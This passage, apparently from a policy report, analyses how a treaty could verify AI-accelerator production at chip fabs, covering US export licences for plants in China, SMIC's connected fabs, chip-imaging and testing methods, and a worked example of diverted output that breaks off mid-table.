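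Commerce said it would grant licences for the companies to keep running their existing fabs in China, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. In December 2025 it issued licences for 2026. TSMC's licence for its Nanjing plant lets all its suppliers ship controlled items without applying individually, according to a company statement in a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted. So the new licence still covers a whole plant, but it lasts only a year. The Dalian licence also limits the quantity of equipment, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

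| Plant | Product | Permit until the end of 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | Nearly all controlled items except EUV | Annual licence; converting lines to a newer product |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | Nearly all controlled items except EUV | Annual licence |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | Listed categories of item | Annual licence with a limit on quantity; 2027 licence under negotiation |
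| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic, 16nm and older | Not on the public list | Annual licence covering all suppliers |

TSMC's entry in the third column is odd because the list that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025 does not include its Nanjing fab, although news reports agree that the fab had the same status as the Korean plants. Outsiders therefore could not look up the fab's terms in that list.

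### When is a new machine an expansion?

SK Hynix and the Commerce Department have spent much of the autumn of 2026 arguing over Mod B, a partly empty cleanroom at Dalian. SK Hynix built it in 2023, but a slump in memory prices stopped the company from installing most of the machines. Prices have since risen sharply, and Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, wants to fill the space. SK Hynix argues that this would not add capacity because the cleanroom already exists, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026).

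This argument is weak if capacity means the number of wafers a plant can process, since an empty room adds none, but Commerce had not defined the term clearly enough to settle this. At a meeting in late October, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler held to the policy against expansion and upgrades, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department had not formally refused the licence, and was negotiating a separate one for maintaining the plant in 2027. Even with Commerce's approval, SK Hynix would need the Treasury to waive its restrictions on American investment in China.

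There is a similar problem with the word "upgrade". A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, describes Samsung's project to convert its Xi'an plant from NAND with about 200 layers of memory cells to 286-layer NAND. Samsung plans to make 5,000 of the newer wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. The company says the upgrade complies with US rules and adds no capacity.

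Even if Samsung is right about the number of wafers, it could still produce much more memory. If each layer stores the same amount of data, a wafer with 286 layers holds 43% more than one with 200. SK Hynix makes 192-layer NAND at Dalian and has permission to go up to 240 layers, according to one of Reuters' sources, which would increase storage per wafer by 25%. Reuters could not establish which equipment the US government had approved for either project, and the bureau answered its questions by repeating the 2025 policy.

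### What a permit for machines can control

This kind of permit works because fabs always need parts and servicing for machines that wear out. American companies such as Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA supply much of this at Dalian. A government that controls the supply can slow a plant down without sending anyone inside, a power the Americans at Votkinsk did not have. It can also limit how advanced a plant's technology becomes by withholding one type of machine, as the United States does with EUV.

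Capacity is harder to limit because a new machine can either replace an old one or be used alongside it. Suppose a plant has 200 etching machines, which carve patterns into the wafer, and 20 wear out each year. Licensing 20 new ones a year should keep its capacity level. If the owner persuades the licensing office that it needs 30, the plant can grow by 5% a year while describing every purchase as maintenance. The owner could also keep old machines running longer than it had claimed they would last. To catch this, officials would need to count the working machines on site, not just the shipments. Newer models may also process more wafers an hour than the ones they replace.

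A permit for machines provides much less information about the plant's products. This hardly matters at Xi'an or Dalian, because a NAND plant is equipped for memory and could not easily switch to making processors. At Wuxi, the distinction between ordinary DRAM and dies for HBM would matter to anyone trying to limit AI accelerators. The missing information would matter most at a foundry such as Nanjing, where one set of machines makes logic chips for many customers. If a customer there ordered a die under a false description, as Sophgo is accused of doing, the records of machines and spare parts would not change, so detecting the order would depend on the foundry rule.

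Controlling the supply of foreign machines also gives governments less leverage over Chinese companies that are learning to manage without them. China's government has told its chipmakers to use domestic tools for half of their new capacity, according to the article on SoylentNews. YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker that these permits don't cover, raised its share of the Chinese market from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026. It overtook Samsung, whose share fell from 36% to 33.5%. Reuters attributes part of the Korean companies' losses to the US restrictions.

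### Objections about predictability

A fab's owner must order equipment long before using it. *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* (Jie, 2025) reported that the Korean companies' first complaint in 2025 was that case-by-case reviews would take time and could disrupt production. The annual licences removed the immediate danger, but the companies must now wait each year to learn whether they can go on importing. In October 2026, SK Hynix still had no 2027 licence for Dalian.

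The old status was less secure than it looked, however. It had no expiry date, but the companies got only four months' notice of losing it, and the law did not require the bureau to consult anyone first. A licence for a fixed term of, say, five years, which the government could revoke only for a listed breach, would probably give an owner more certainty than either arrangement, but it would also make it harder for the government to respond if the technology changed or relations worsened.

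Uncertainty about future access to Western machines may weaken the control. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reported that both companies were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 even as that access became less predictable. An owner who expects to lose access has good reason to stock up early on machines and spare parts, which would let the plant run for longer after a licence ends.

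Other governments also have political objections. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that Washington is placing heavy costs on companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. He quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which urged the Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee notes that Beijing has an interest in dividing Seoul from Washington, but he thinks the complaint deserves an answer.

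SK Hynix can also bargain with investment in the United States. Its subsidiary Solidigm is considering two NAND plants in New York State, at a cost of about $45 billion, and Solidigm's executives want permission to expand in Dalian to help pay for them. They have met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August and revised their applications with the department. The same officials have been pressing foreign chipmakers to build in the United States. The IAEA is not trying to attract factories, so an operator cannot offer it one in return for easier terms. Under MIRI's draft treaty, though, the United States and China would decide which fabs could buy machines, and both would have a commercial interest in those decisions.

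## SMIC's connected fabs in Shanghai

A permit for the machines in one building controls little if wafers can reach them from another building. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported for SemiAnalysis that SMIC had joined two of its fabs with a "wafer bridge", an enclosed passage with an automatic overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. The fabs shared a continuous cleanroom and could work as one plant, but US export rules restricted only one of them.

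### Two buildings under different rules

SMIC was working on advanced logic for AI chips in the restricted building. The building's operator was on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American equipment. The other building officially ran only older processes, and it could import any machine except the few, such as EUV lithography machines, that governments barred from China.

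That freedom was valuable because most chipmaking machines can be used for more than one generation of chips. In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, an industry analyst explained that lithography determines how fine a pattern is, and that a machine for depositing metal can work on both coarse and fine patterns. An older-process fab could therefore buy much of the equipment an advanced one needed.

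The article's text does not name the buildings or the city. They are most likely in Shanghai, because SMIC South China, which runs the company's most advanced line, has its address there. The Entity List gives companies' names and addresses, and the changes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) may help identify who owned the unrestricted building.

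| SMIC company | Before December 2024 | From December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC South China | Listed | Licences normally refused; controls extended to more foreign-made machines |
| SMIC Shanghai | Listed | Licences normally refused, with some case-by-case review |
| SMIC Advanced Technology R&D (Shanghai) | Not listed | Listed; licences normally refused; controls extended to more foreign-made machines |

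The bureau added the R&D company because it had acquired, or tried to acquire, American tools or components that might support advanced production at listed companies' plants. This closely matches SemiAnalysis' account, but the bureau did not mention a bridge. It also added a research centre in Beijing for the same reason, so the connected fabs could conceivably be there. SMIC itself was already on the list, but its R&D subsidiary had not been.

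Patel's team worked partly from satellite photographs, which can show a passage between buildings but not what moves through it. The article gives no count of wafers crossing the bridge, and its claim that SMIC shared machines this way is an inference. Chipmakers also have innocent reasons to connect buildings, such as keeping expensive machines busy or covering for one that breaks down. The article includes no comment from SMIC, which does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the account.

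### The American response

Five weeks after the article, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a red flag for exporters. If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins a customer's building to one that makes advanced chips, the exporter must treat both as a single facility unless the bureau issues a formal opinion that the plant's process is not advanced. The rule did not name SMIC.

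Representative John Moolenaar cited the SMIC bridge in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He welcomed parts of the new package but objected that the rules still applied to individual fabs instead of whole companies, according to Tom's Hardware. The Chinese memory maker CXMT also had plants linked by wafer bridges. After a later rule change, a speaker on ChinaTalk said that CXMT would lose American equipment for all the plants that bridges joined to its advanced fabs.

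The red flag depends on a physical connection between fabs, but a worker could push several lots of wafers across a road on a trolley. Patel's team described a company called Pengjin that was free to import most machines while building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. The team linked both companies to Huawei. An importer could also have a machine delivered to a warehouse and move it into a restricted fab later. Patel and colleagues therefore wanted officials to keep checking how a buyer uses a machine after it is installed.

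### How two false accounts can both balance

SMIC's alleged purpose was to let a restricted line use unrestricted machines. Under a treaty limiting AI chips, an operator might instead use a bridge between buildings to hide output. It could start accelerator wafers in a building declared as making only older chips, send them to the advanced building for their finest layers, and bring them back to finish and ship.

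Suppose the older-process building starts and ships 20,000 wafers a month and the advanced building 10,000. Each month, 3,000 of the older-process building's wafers go to the advanced building and back, and become accelerators. If nobody records the crossings, both buildings' accounts still balance, because every wafer leaves from the building where it started. But the advanced building has made 30% more advanced wafers than it declared.

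However, the lithography machines would have done extra work. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print each of the finest layers in several exposures. Suppose, for illustration, that an advanced wafer needs 30 of these critical exposures and an older type needs six. The 3,000 travelling wafers get 20 of their exposures in the advanced building and the other ten in the building where they started.

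| Per month | Older-process building | Advanced building | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started and shipped | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Critical exposures implied by the declaration | 120,000 | 300,000 | 420,000 |
| Critical exposures made | 132,000 | 360,000 | 492,000 |
| Excess | 10% | 20% | 17% |

Inspectors could therefore compare critical exposures with wafer starts. The advanced building should average 30 exposures per wafer started there, but it averages 36. Inspectors could count the masks for each product to stop the operator from declaring a higher normal figure, since each mask normally accounts for one exposure per wafer.

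The comparison would miss a smaller fraud. If the operator sent only 300 wafers a month to the advanced building, that building would make 6,000 extra exposures, or 2%. The operator could attribute these to test wafers or reprinted layers. At 38 good dies per wafer, those 300 wafers would still provide about 11,400 accelerator dies a month.

A counter on the track would be more sensitive. The 3,000 wafers fill 120 lots, which would cross the bridge at least 240 times a month, or eight times a day. The counter would have to record each crossing and the identity of the lot, because the difference between arrivals and departures would be zero. Regular legitimate traffic would make the suspicious lots harder to pick out, and the counter would miss any lot that a worker carried out through a door.

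The fab's production logs would show transfers by any route, because a lot declared as an older product should have no steps on machines in the advanced building. The operator controls these logs, but the machines keep records too. According to Patel and colleagues, all advanced chipmaking equipment sends some detailed data to its manufacturer's support staff, but China's national security laws prohibit American companies from passing this data to foreign parties. A treaty that relied on machine logs would need China to make an exception to these laws.

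### Where the accounts should begin and end

Nuclear inspectors divide an enrichment plant into material balance areas and measure every transfer between them. Similarly, where a bridge connects two fab buildings, inspectors can treat each building as its own area and put instruments on the bridge, or draw one boundary around both buildings and ignore the bridge.

The single boundary is simpler, and the bureau took this approach with its red flag. Moving wafers between the buildings would no longer hide them from the wafer count. But inspectors would have to work out which of 30,000 wafers a month carried accelerators, including wafers from a building that might otherwise have been exempt. The operator would have to open that building to inspection too, and would probably object if the building made only ordinary chips.

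Separate boundaries would work only if somebody counted what crossed them. The December 2024 rule, for example, has a licence exception that lets exporters send some types of high-bandwidth memory to certain packaging plants in China, but they must count the stacks in the finished packages that come back. If the numbers sent and returned differ by more than 1%, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to the bureau within 60 days. This tolerance still leaves some room for diversion, since 1% of a million stacks is 10,000, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each.

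Moolenaar's objection implies a wider boundary, around the whole company. Patel and colleagues would go further and treat all fabs in China as interchangeable, because they assume nobody can control how a machine is used once it is in the country. Later events give this some support. In September 2025 the United States put two Chinese companies on the Entity List for acquiring equipment for SMIC's listed companies in Beijing, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. A boundary around SMIC alone would not have included either buyer.

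The best unit for a treaty to inspect is probably a whole site, including every building that wafers can reach without passing an inspected gate. A national boundary suits an export ban, but it is less useful for checking output because it doesn't show inspectors where to look. The operator would declare each unfinished lot it sent to another site, and the receiving site would declare its arrival. Fabs rarely need to send half-finished wafers elsewhere, so inspectors could check many of these transfers.

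### How outsiders found SMIC's 7nm chips

The public learned of SMIC's 7nm-class production from a product teardown, not from an inspector or a declaration. In July 2022 TechInsights, the company that later found the TSMC die in Huawei's accelerator, announced in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that it had opened a bitcoin-mining machine and found a chip that SMIC appeared to have made on a 7nm-class process. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* reported that the chip had been shipping since July 2021, about a year before the announcement. Making and packaging a chip takes at least 16 weeks by the industry times given earlier, so SMIC must have started the first wafers at least 15 months before the announcement.

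Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people had expected the news because they had long known that designers were sending SMIC finished designs for the process. An inspectorate with contacts among chip designers and mask makers might have learned of the process sooner too, though knowing about the designs would not have told it how many wafers SMIC made.

The findings of a teardown can also be disputed. *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) compared three of the chip's key dimensions with those of TSMC's processes. Two were the same as on TSMC's 10nm process, and the third was larger. TechInsights did a further comparison with TSMC's 7nm process and confirmed its finding, but SMIC could still have disputed it under a treaty that defined restricted fabs by node name. A teardown also cannot show which machines made the chip or which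 building they were in.

The second discovery was much quicker. Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone at the end of August 2023, and within about a week TechInsights had opened one and identified a 7nm-class SMIC processor. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed it, according to CSIS. Given the same 16-week minimum, SMIC must have started the wafers by early May, about four months before the teardown, and probably earlier, since Huawei needed a stock of phones to sell. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) says only that the process reached volume production that year.

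The difference is probably due more to the products than to better detection. Analysts were waiting for Huawei's new phone and anyone in China could buy one, while few people outside the industry would have thought to open an obscure mining machine. Accelerators go mainly to data centres, and a government that kept them in its own buildings might prevent outsiders from ever obtaining one.

### How far apart the estimates are

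A teardown of one chip cannot show how many others SMIC made. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC had run "tens of thousands" of wafers of the main die for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, which could mean 20,000 or 90,000. Each wafer holds about 80 of these dies. SMIC's yield was unknown, though the team had heard that yields on large dies were poor. At a 20% yield, 20,000 wafers would give 320,000 good dies, while 90,000 wafers at 65% would give almost 4.7 million, about 15 times as many.

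SemiAnalysis later concluded that TSMC had made 2.9 million of the dies, the vast majority. If that majority was at least 80%, SMIC made at most about 725,000. That many dies would have taken 14,000 wafers at a 65% yield or 45,000 at 20%, so "tens of thousands" of SMIC wafers fits the later account only if the yield was low.

Capacity figures narrow the range very little. Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* reproduces a table from the research firm TrendForce that lists SMIC's SN1 fab in Shanghai at 15,000 wafers a month, with planned growth to 35,000. At 52 good dies per wafer, 15,000 wafers could yield from zero to 780,000 accelerator dies a month, depending on the product mix.

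Newer estimates also differ widely. In June 2025 Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 for the same year, about four times as many, partly because it counted accelerators built from stockpiled TSMC dies. Neither figure measures SMIC's output directly.

Such estimates may become less reliable. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* says that detailed knowledge of the Chinese industry is increasingly hard to get, and warns that predictions based on teardowns can mislead. If inspectors could check SMIC's declaration only against an estimate with a fourfold range, SMIC could understate its output by half and still fall within that range.

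## Comparing finished chips with their design files

TechInsights identified SMIC's process from just one phone, but it did not have to judge whether SMIC had declared the chip honestly. An inspector with a die from a declared lot would have to check both that the die matches the operator's design file and that the file describes the declared product. A fab could pass the first check and fail the second. For example, TSMC presumably printed Sophgo's dies exactly as the file specified, so they would have passed the first check.

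Researchers have mostly studied whether a die matches its design file because chip buyers worry that someone at a foundry could add or alter circuits. Such changes are called hardware Trojans.

### Four chips and a few swapped circuits

Puschner and colleagues presented one of the most useful experiments of this kind at a security conference in 2023. They had four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28nm processes, and a layout file for each. They introduced a few differences between the chips and their files, then tried to find them. They photographed the transistor layer from the back of each chip with a scanning electron microscope, which uses a beam of electrons and can show details of a few nanometres.

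Designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, ready-made circuits that each perform one simple operation. The team created tiny differences by swapping individual cells. Software compared each cell in the images with a typical example of the type listed in the file and flagged poor matches for people to examine.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and reported that the procedure caught every swap on the three older chips. All the swaps it missed and most of its false alarms were on the 28nm chip.

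To test whether better microscopes would have solved the problem, Dorschel's team combined 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared cells by the positions of their vertical connections. This method found every swap, including those the original procedure had missed. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips, but more on the 65nm chip, where bright spots in the images looked like connections.

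However, every chip contained some cells that did different jobs but looked the same or almost the same. The 28nm chip had the most. The team expects the problem to be worse in finer processes and thinks sharper images alone will not solve it. In a design exercise, they found that swapping two or three such cells could disable a processor's main protection against untrusted programs. A designer can prevent this by avoiding the confusable cells, which made a 28nm test design only 0.013% larger.

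A treaty would need this level of precision if it required AI chips to keep tamper-proof activity logs, as Baker's would, because a few altered cells might disable the log. The inspection would also be slow, since preparing and imaging a chip to recover its whole circuit can take weeks to months (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, *SAMSEM*, 2026).

Most of that time goes into taking the chip apart. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, describes the usual steps. Technicians dissolve the package with acid and often cut through one die to learn what each layer contains. They then strip another die layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, photographing each layer and joining the pictures. A mistake can ruin a layer before anyone has photographed it, so perfect results require several samples. Puschner's team avoided most of this by imaging only the transistor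 layer.

### Recognising an accelerator is easier

An inspector who only wants to know whether a die is an AI accelerator can ignore individual cells and look at much larger features: the size of the die, many copies of the same arithmetic block, large areas of on-chip memory, and the connections for HBM.

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) demonstrates a cheap way to see such features. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,100 nm, and an ordinary digital camera can detect light just below that. Huang removed the camera's infrared filter, shone a small lamp on the back of a chip that was already on a circuit board, and photographed the circuits through the silicon. Each exposure takes several seconds. An earlier experiment with the same idea used a machine that cost about a million dollars.

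The pictures show details down to one or two micrometres, which is too coarse to show a single logic gate but fine enough to count the chip's main blocks and outline its memory arrays. Huang estimates that even on a process finer than 10nm, the method could measure a memory array to within a few rows or columns.

The processing units on Nvidia's H100 are much larger than they need to be to show up in such pictures. The 814 mm² die has 144 of them, nearly identical and each more than a millimetre across. At 1.86 micrometres per pixel, the resolution of one of Huang's pictures, each unit would be several hundred pixels wide. The whole die would take about 235 million pixels, or ten pictures from a 24-megapixel camera, plus extra for overlap.

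HBM connections may be even easier to find before packaging, because a die's contact pads are on its surface and visible under an ordinary microscope. Each HBM stack exchanges data over at least 1,024 connections, so the processor needs dense blocks of pads where the stacks will sit. An inspector would learn very little from the pads about how the processor works.

Inspectors could combine these quick checks with a slow, thorough examination of one die of each large design, keeping the infrared picture as a reference to compare with later samples. This fits Scher and Thiergart's suggestion that inspectors confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips match the intended design. The amount of slow work would then depend on the number of designs, and most of TSMC's thousands of products are too small or too old to need it.

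### The newest chips are harder

Published research lags well behind the fabs that a treaty would cover. In the survey by Karadağ and colleagues, most of the papers that state which process they studied cover 180nm to 28nm. Only four cover FinFETs, the upright transistors that Intel introduced at 22nm, and none covers the gate-all-around transistors of the newest processes. Commercial laboratories are further ahead, as TechInsights' work on SMIC's 7nm-class chips shows, but they publish fewer details of their methods.

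Finer circuits also take longer to photograph. A complete electron-microscope image of one layer of an H100, with 5 nm pixels, would require about 326,000 pictures of 100 million pixels each. At ten million pixels a second, the microscope would have to run for 38 days without a break. For comparison, *CRESS* (2026), a study of reverse-engineering attacks, mentions up to 1,000 pictures per layer.

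Software has made images of chips much easier to read. Gehrmann and colleagues adapted an image-recognition model from Meta to trace the metal wires in chips, using images of 14 chips from older processes down to 20nm. After training on seven of them, the model had an error rate of 5.53% on the other seven, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method they could reproduce. The error rate counts false connections and breaks, which would spoil a reconstruction of the whole circuit but matter little to someone looking for rows of identical arithmetic blocks.

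A single cross-section remains useful on any process. According to *CRESS*, it shows the materials and dimensions of the layers, and a laboratory with a database of known processes may be able to identify the one used to make the die. An inspector could use it to check a declared node without reading the customer's circuit.

Infrared inspection needs a bare chip back, so someone would have to remove any lid or heat sink. Huang estimates that 0.3 mm of silicon passes only about a tenth of the light at 1,000 nm. A full-thickness wafer is about 0.78 mm thick, so roughly 0.3% of the light would get through, and the camera would need a longer wavelength and a more sensitive detector. Intel's 18A process also puts power wiring on the back of the wafer, where it blocks the view, and TSMC plans to do the same in its A16 process.

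Finally, the makers of the experimental chips were not trying to disguise them. A designer who expected an inspection could break up the regular rows of arithmetic blocks, scatter the memory, or add circuits that suggested another use. Each disguise would make the chip larger or slower, or increase its power use. A designer might fool a hurried inspector who only glanced at the pattern, but would find it hard to hide a large share of the die from one who measured the total area of arithmetic and memory.

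### Looking inside with X-rays

X-rays can pass through a chip's layers, so in principle they can image the chip without anyone stripping the layers off. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which a computer reconstructs the picture from the patterns X-rays make as they scatter from many overlapping spots.

EPFL's *X-ray world record* reported that in 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used this method to image a commercial 7nm chip with a resolution of 4 nm. Their previous record, from 2017, was 15 nm. The X-ray beam had wobbled slightly during long exposures, so they took bursts of short exposures instead, used the differences between them to work out where the beam had been, and added the matching ones together. They called the technique burst ptychography.

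The sample was a column less than 5 micrometres across, which the researchers cut out of the chip with an ion beam. This destroyed the chip, though the X-rays left the column intact. Collecting the data took 40 hours, and an upgrade to the X-ray source might reduce this to one hour, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). An H100 die has room for about 41 million such columns, so imaging them all at one an hour would take about 4,700 years.

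*High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes its X-ray imaging method as too slow for large-scale chip inspection. It proposes speeding the method up by taking advantage of the regular way manufacturers lay down a chip's structures.

*Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nm at HEPS, a new X-ray source near Beijing. The demonstration used a test chart, which is much easier to image than a chip. If the method works on chips, Chinese and American inspectors would each have a suitable machine at home and would not need to send samples to the other country.

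The second advance uses a laboratory instrument instead of one of these building-sized X-ray sources. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) fitted a better detector to an instrument at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They imaged part of a 130nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with the old detector, and calculated that less than two hours of data would have given a similar picture. But they had thinned the sample to a few micrometres of wiring and silicon, and the finest detail they could see was still many times larger than a modern transistor.

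| Method | Sample | Finest detail | Amount imaged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared camera, 2023 | Finished 55nm chip | 1–2 micrometres | Whole die, 8 mm wide | Several seconds per exposure |
| NIST laboratory X-rays, 2026 | Thinned 130nm chip | 75–80 nm | About 1,200 cubic micrometres | Just over 10 hours |
| Swiss X-ray source, 2024 | Column cut from a 7nm chip | 4 nm | Less than 5 micrometres across | 40 hours |

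X-rays would therefore be more useful for settling disputes about a process, such as the one over SMIC's 7nm chips, than for classifying products. The cheapest of the three methods has the worst resolution, but only it can image a whole die quickly enough for routine inspections.

### Products that look like accelerators

An operator who wanted to hide accelerators among permitted products would choose products that resembled accelerators. Phone processors would be a poor choice because their dies are much smaller.

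Gaming graphics processors resemble accelerators most closely. They have the same kinds of arithmetic block, and their dies can be nearly as large. They normally use ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board, so they have no pads for HBM, and they have circuits for driving a display. But some gaming cards and accelerators use the same die. Nvidia used one of about 609 mm² in both the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card, and the L40S, an accelerator for data centres. The RTX 4090's total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,285, above the American threshold of 4,800. A treaty would have to count every such die as an accelerator or track it to the company that builds the cards.

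Networking chips, which direct data between computers, can also be very large. Fast serial links fill their edges, and much of the rest is memory for data packets and lookup tables, leaving little room for matrix arithmetic. Finding HBM or network links would not settle a doubtful case, because some of Broadcom's Jericho router chips use HBM and Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator has 24 Ethernet ports. The hardest case would be a switch with a large arithmetic section, which a designer could defend because some existing switches add up results from several accelerators as the data pass through. Inspectors would then have to measure how fast the chip could calculate.

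Bitcoin miners consist mostly of one small circuit repeated many times, which in a blurred picture might resemble an accelerator's arithmetic blocks. The circuit repeatedly scrambles a short piece of data and needs almost no memory, so the lack of large memory arrays distinguishes a miner from an accelerator. Mining dies are also usually small. However, an accelerator die that held mostly arithmetic and was meant for stacking on a separate memory die could look a lot like a miner. The best sign that it was an accelerator would be a dense grid of contacts for joining the two dies. The customer's name might not help if it belonged to a group like Bitmain and Sophgo, which sells both kinds of chip.

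Server processors increasingly include circuits for AI. Most of the die still consists of a few dozen or more large general-purpose cores and their memory. The matrix circuits take up a small part of each core, but their combined performance can be high. Intel gives a rate of 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per core per clock cycle, so a processor with 128 such cores running at 2 GHz would have a TPP of about 4,200, not far below the 4,800 threshold. No feature separates allowed processors from forbidden ones near the threshold, so the treaty would need a numerical limit. Inspectors could use the share of the die that does matrix arithmetic as a second test.

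Accelerators are hardest to recognize when they are made as small dies to be joined later. AMD's MI300X accelerator has eight computing dies of roughly 115 mm² each, about the size of a phone processor, on top of larger dies that connect to the HBM. An inspector who looked only for large dies or HBM pads would miss the computing dies, but could still recognize them by their arithmetic blocks and the contacts for joining them to other dies. However, AMD puts the same computing dies in the MI300A, which also contains ordinary processor cores. If a designer used one small die in both laptops and accelerators, inspectors could not tell from the die which product it was for and would have to look at the finished package.

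### Accelerators with parts switched off

Some permitted chips contain the hardware of a restricted accelerator. Nvidia's H20, its weaker model for China, reportedly uses the same die as the H100 with much of its computing power unavailable. The H20's TPP is 2,368, about 15% of the H100's. The two dies would look the same in a photograph, and probably in an X-ray too unless the operator knew exactly where to look.

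How the manufacturer switched the parts off therefore matters. It can break tiny fuses inside the chip, which is normally permanent, or rely on software, which someone could later change. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine one cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. A government with access to a chip's designer might be able to have such a limit removed deliberately.

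Inspectors would be safest counting each die at the full performance of its design. That would be unfair to manufacturers that sell defective dies as slower products, because a die with a third of its processing units broken would count the same as a perfect one. As a compromise, inspectors could deduct only the performance of parts that the manufacturer had permanently disconnected, and check a sample by trying to turn those parts back on.

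### What an electrical test can reveal

An electrical test costs much less than taking a chip apart and keeps the customer's layout secret. An inspector could ask the operator to add a standard matrix calculation to its usual tests on a sample of chips, and measure each chip's performance in operations per second. From a large sample, the inspector could also estimate the yield, which the foundry would prefer to hide.

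The test needs software that runs on the chip, which the designer usually supplies. The test also works best after packaging, when an accelerator has its memory. On a bare wafer, inspectors could test only what the probes and the designer's test circuits allowed.

The main danger is a chip that behaves differently during a test. Dorschel and colleagues recommend electrical tests as routine and inexpensive, but say the tests give limited assurance because an altered circuit can wait for a rare signal before acting. An accelerator could also run slowly until it received a secret code. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test.

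Huang proposes combining a self-test with an infrared picture. A designer can build the self-test so that faking the right answers would take enough extra circuitry to show up in the picture. He thinks this would need only a few extra bits of stored data on a 28nm process, and more on finer processes. For a suspected accelerator, the same pairing works without a special self-test. If a die is full of arithmetic blocks but the test finds almost no arithmetic performance, the inspector should ask what the blocks are for.

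### Checking the masks

Inspectors could also look at the masks, which carry the same patterns at four times the size. Mask makers already have machines that compare a mask with its design file to find defects. Checking a mask set once could cover every wafer the fab prints with it, while checking a sampled die covers only one lot.

A full set of masks contains the whole design, so inspecting it would expose the customer more than any other check, and inspectors would rarely need to. A mask for the top of the chip shows the size of the die and the layout of its contact pads, including those for HBM, but almost nothing about the circuits underneath. A mask for the transistor layer would show the arithmetic blocks and memory arrays, but also detail that a competitor could use. Inspectors could view this mask through a device that blurs the image to the resolution of an infrared camera.

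The masks would also help inspectors decide which designs to examine. An 814 mm² accelerator fills nearly all the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, while eight copies of a 100 mm² phone processor could fit in the same space. So an inspector could pick out the few masks with one or two very large patterns, then look separately for small dies with many arithmetic blocks.

Inspecting masks works only if the fab prints with the masks it shows. An operator could present a set for a phone processor and print with a different set, and a foundry with its own mask shop could make the second set without any outside supplier knowing. Lithography machines read an identification code on each mask, so their logs would reveal the switch unless the operator had copied the code or altered the logs. To catch a copied code, an inspector could compare the contact pads on a few finished dies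 with the mask that supposedly printed them. This would need only a microscope and access to the wafers before they left the fab.

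## A worked example of a diverted production line

No fab has ever operated under a declared-output regime, so there is no real case of cheating to draw on. This example uses round figures for an invented fab to show how much an operator could hide by different methods and how long inspectors would take to notice.

The fab has a licence to start 30,000 wafers a month, in 1,200 lots of 25. It declares that 10,000 of the wafers carry accelerators with 800 mm² dies and that the other 20,000 carry phone processors. Each accelerator wafer holds 64 dies and 60% of them work, so the declared output is 384,000 good accelerator dies a month. A wafer spends three months in the line, so the line holds 90,000 unfinished wafers at any time.

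The operator wants to divert 1,000 accelerator wafers (40 lots) a month, which would supply 38,400 good dies, a tenth of the declared output. Baker's lower estimate for a serious violation was 10,000 chips. If each chip used one die, the fab could divert that many in about eight days.

### The wafer balance

Inspectors could keep a balance for this fab like the one the IAEA keeps for an enrichment plant:

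wafers unaccounted for = opening stock + starts − shipments − scrap − closing stock

Stock here means the unfinished wafers in the line. The table assumes that the fab normally scraps 600 wafers a month, or 2% of its starts.

| Wafers in a month, as declared | Honest month | 1,000 wafers taken | 1,000 wafers taken and declared as scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
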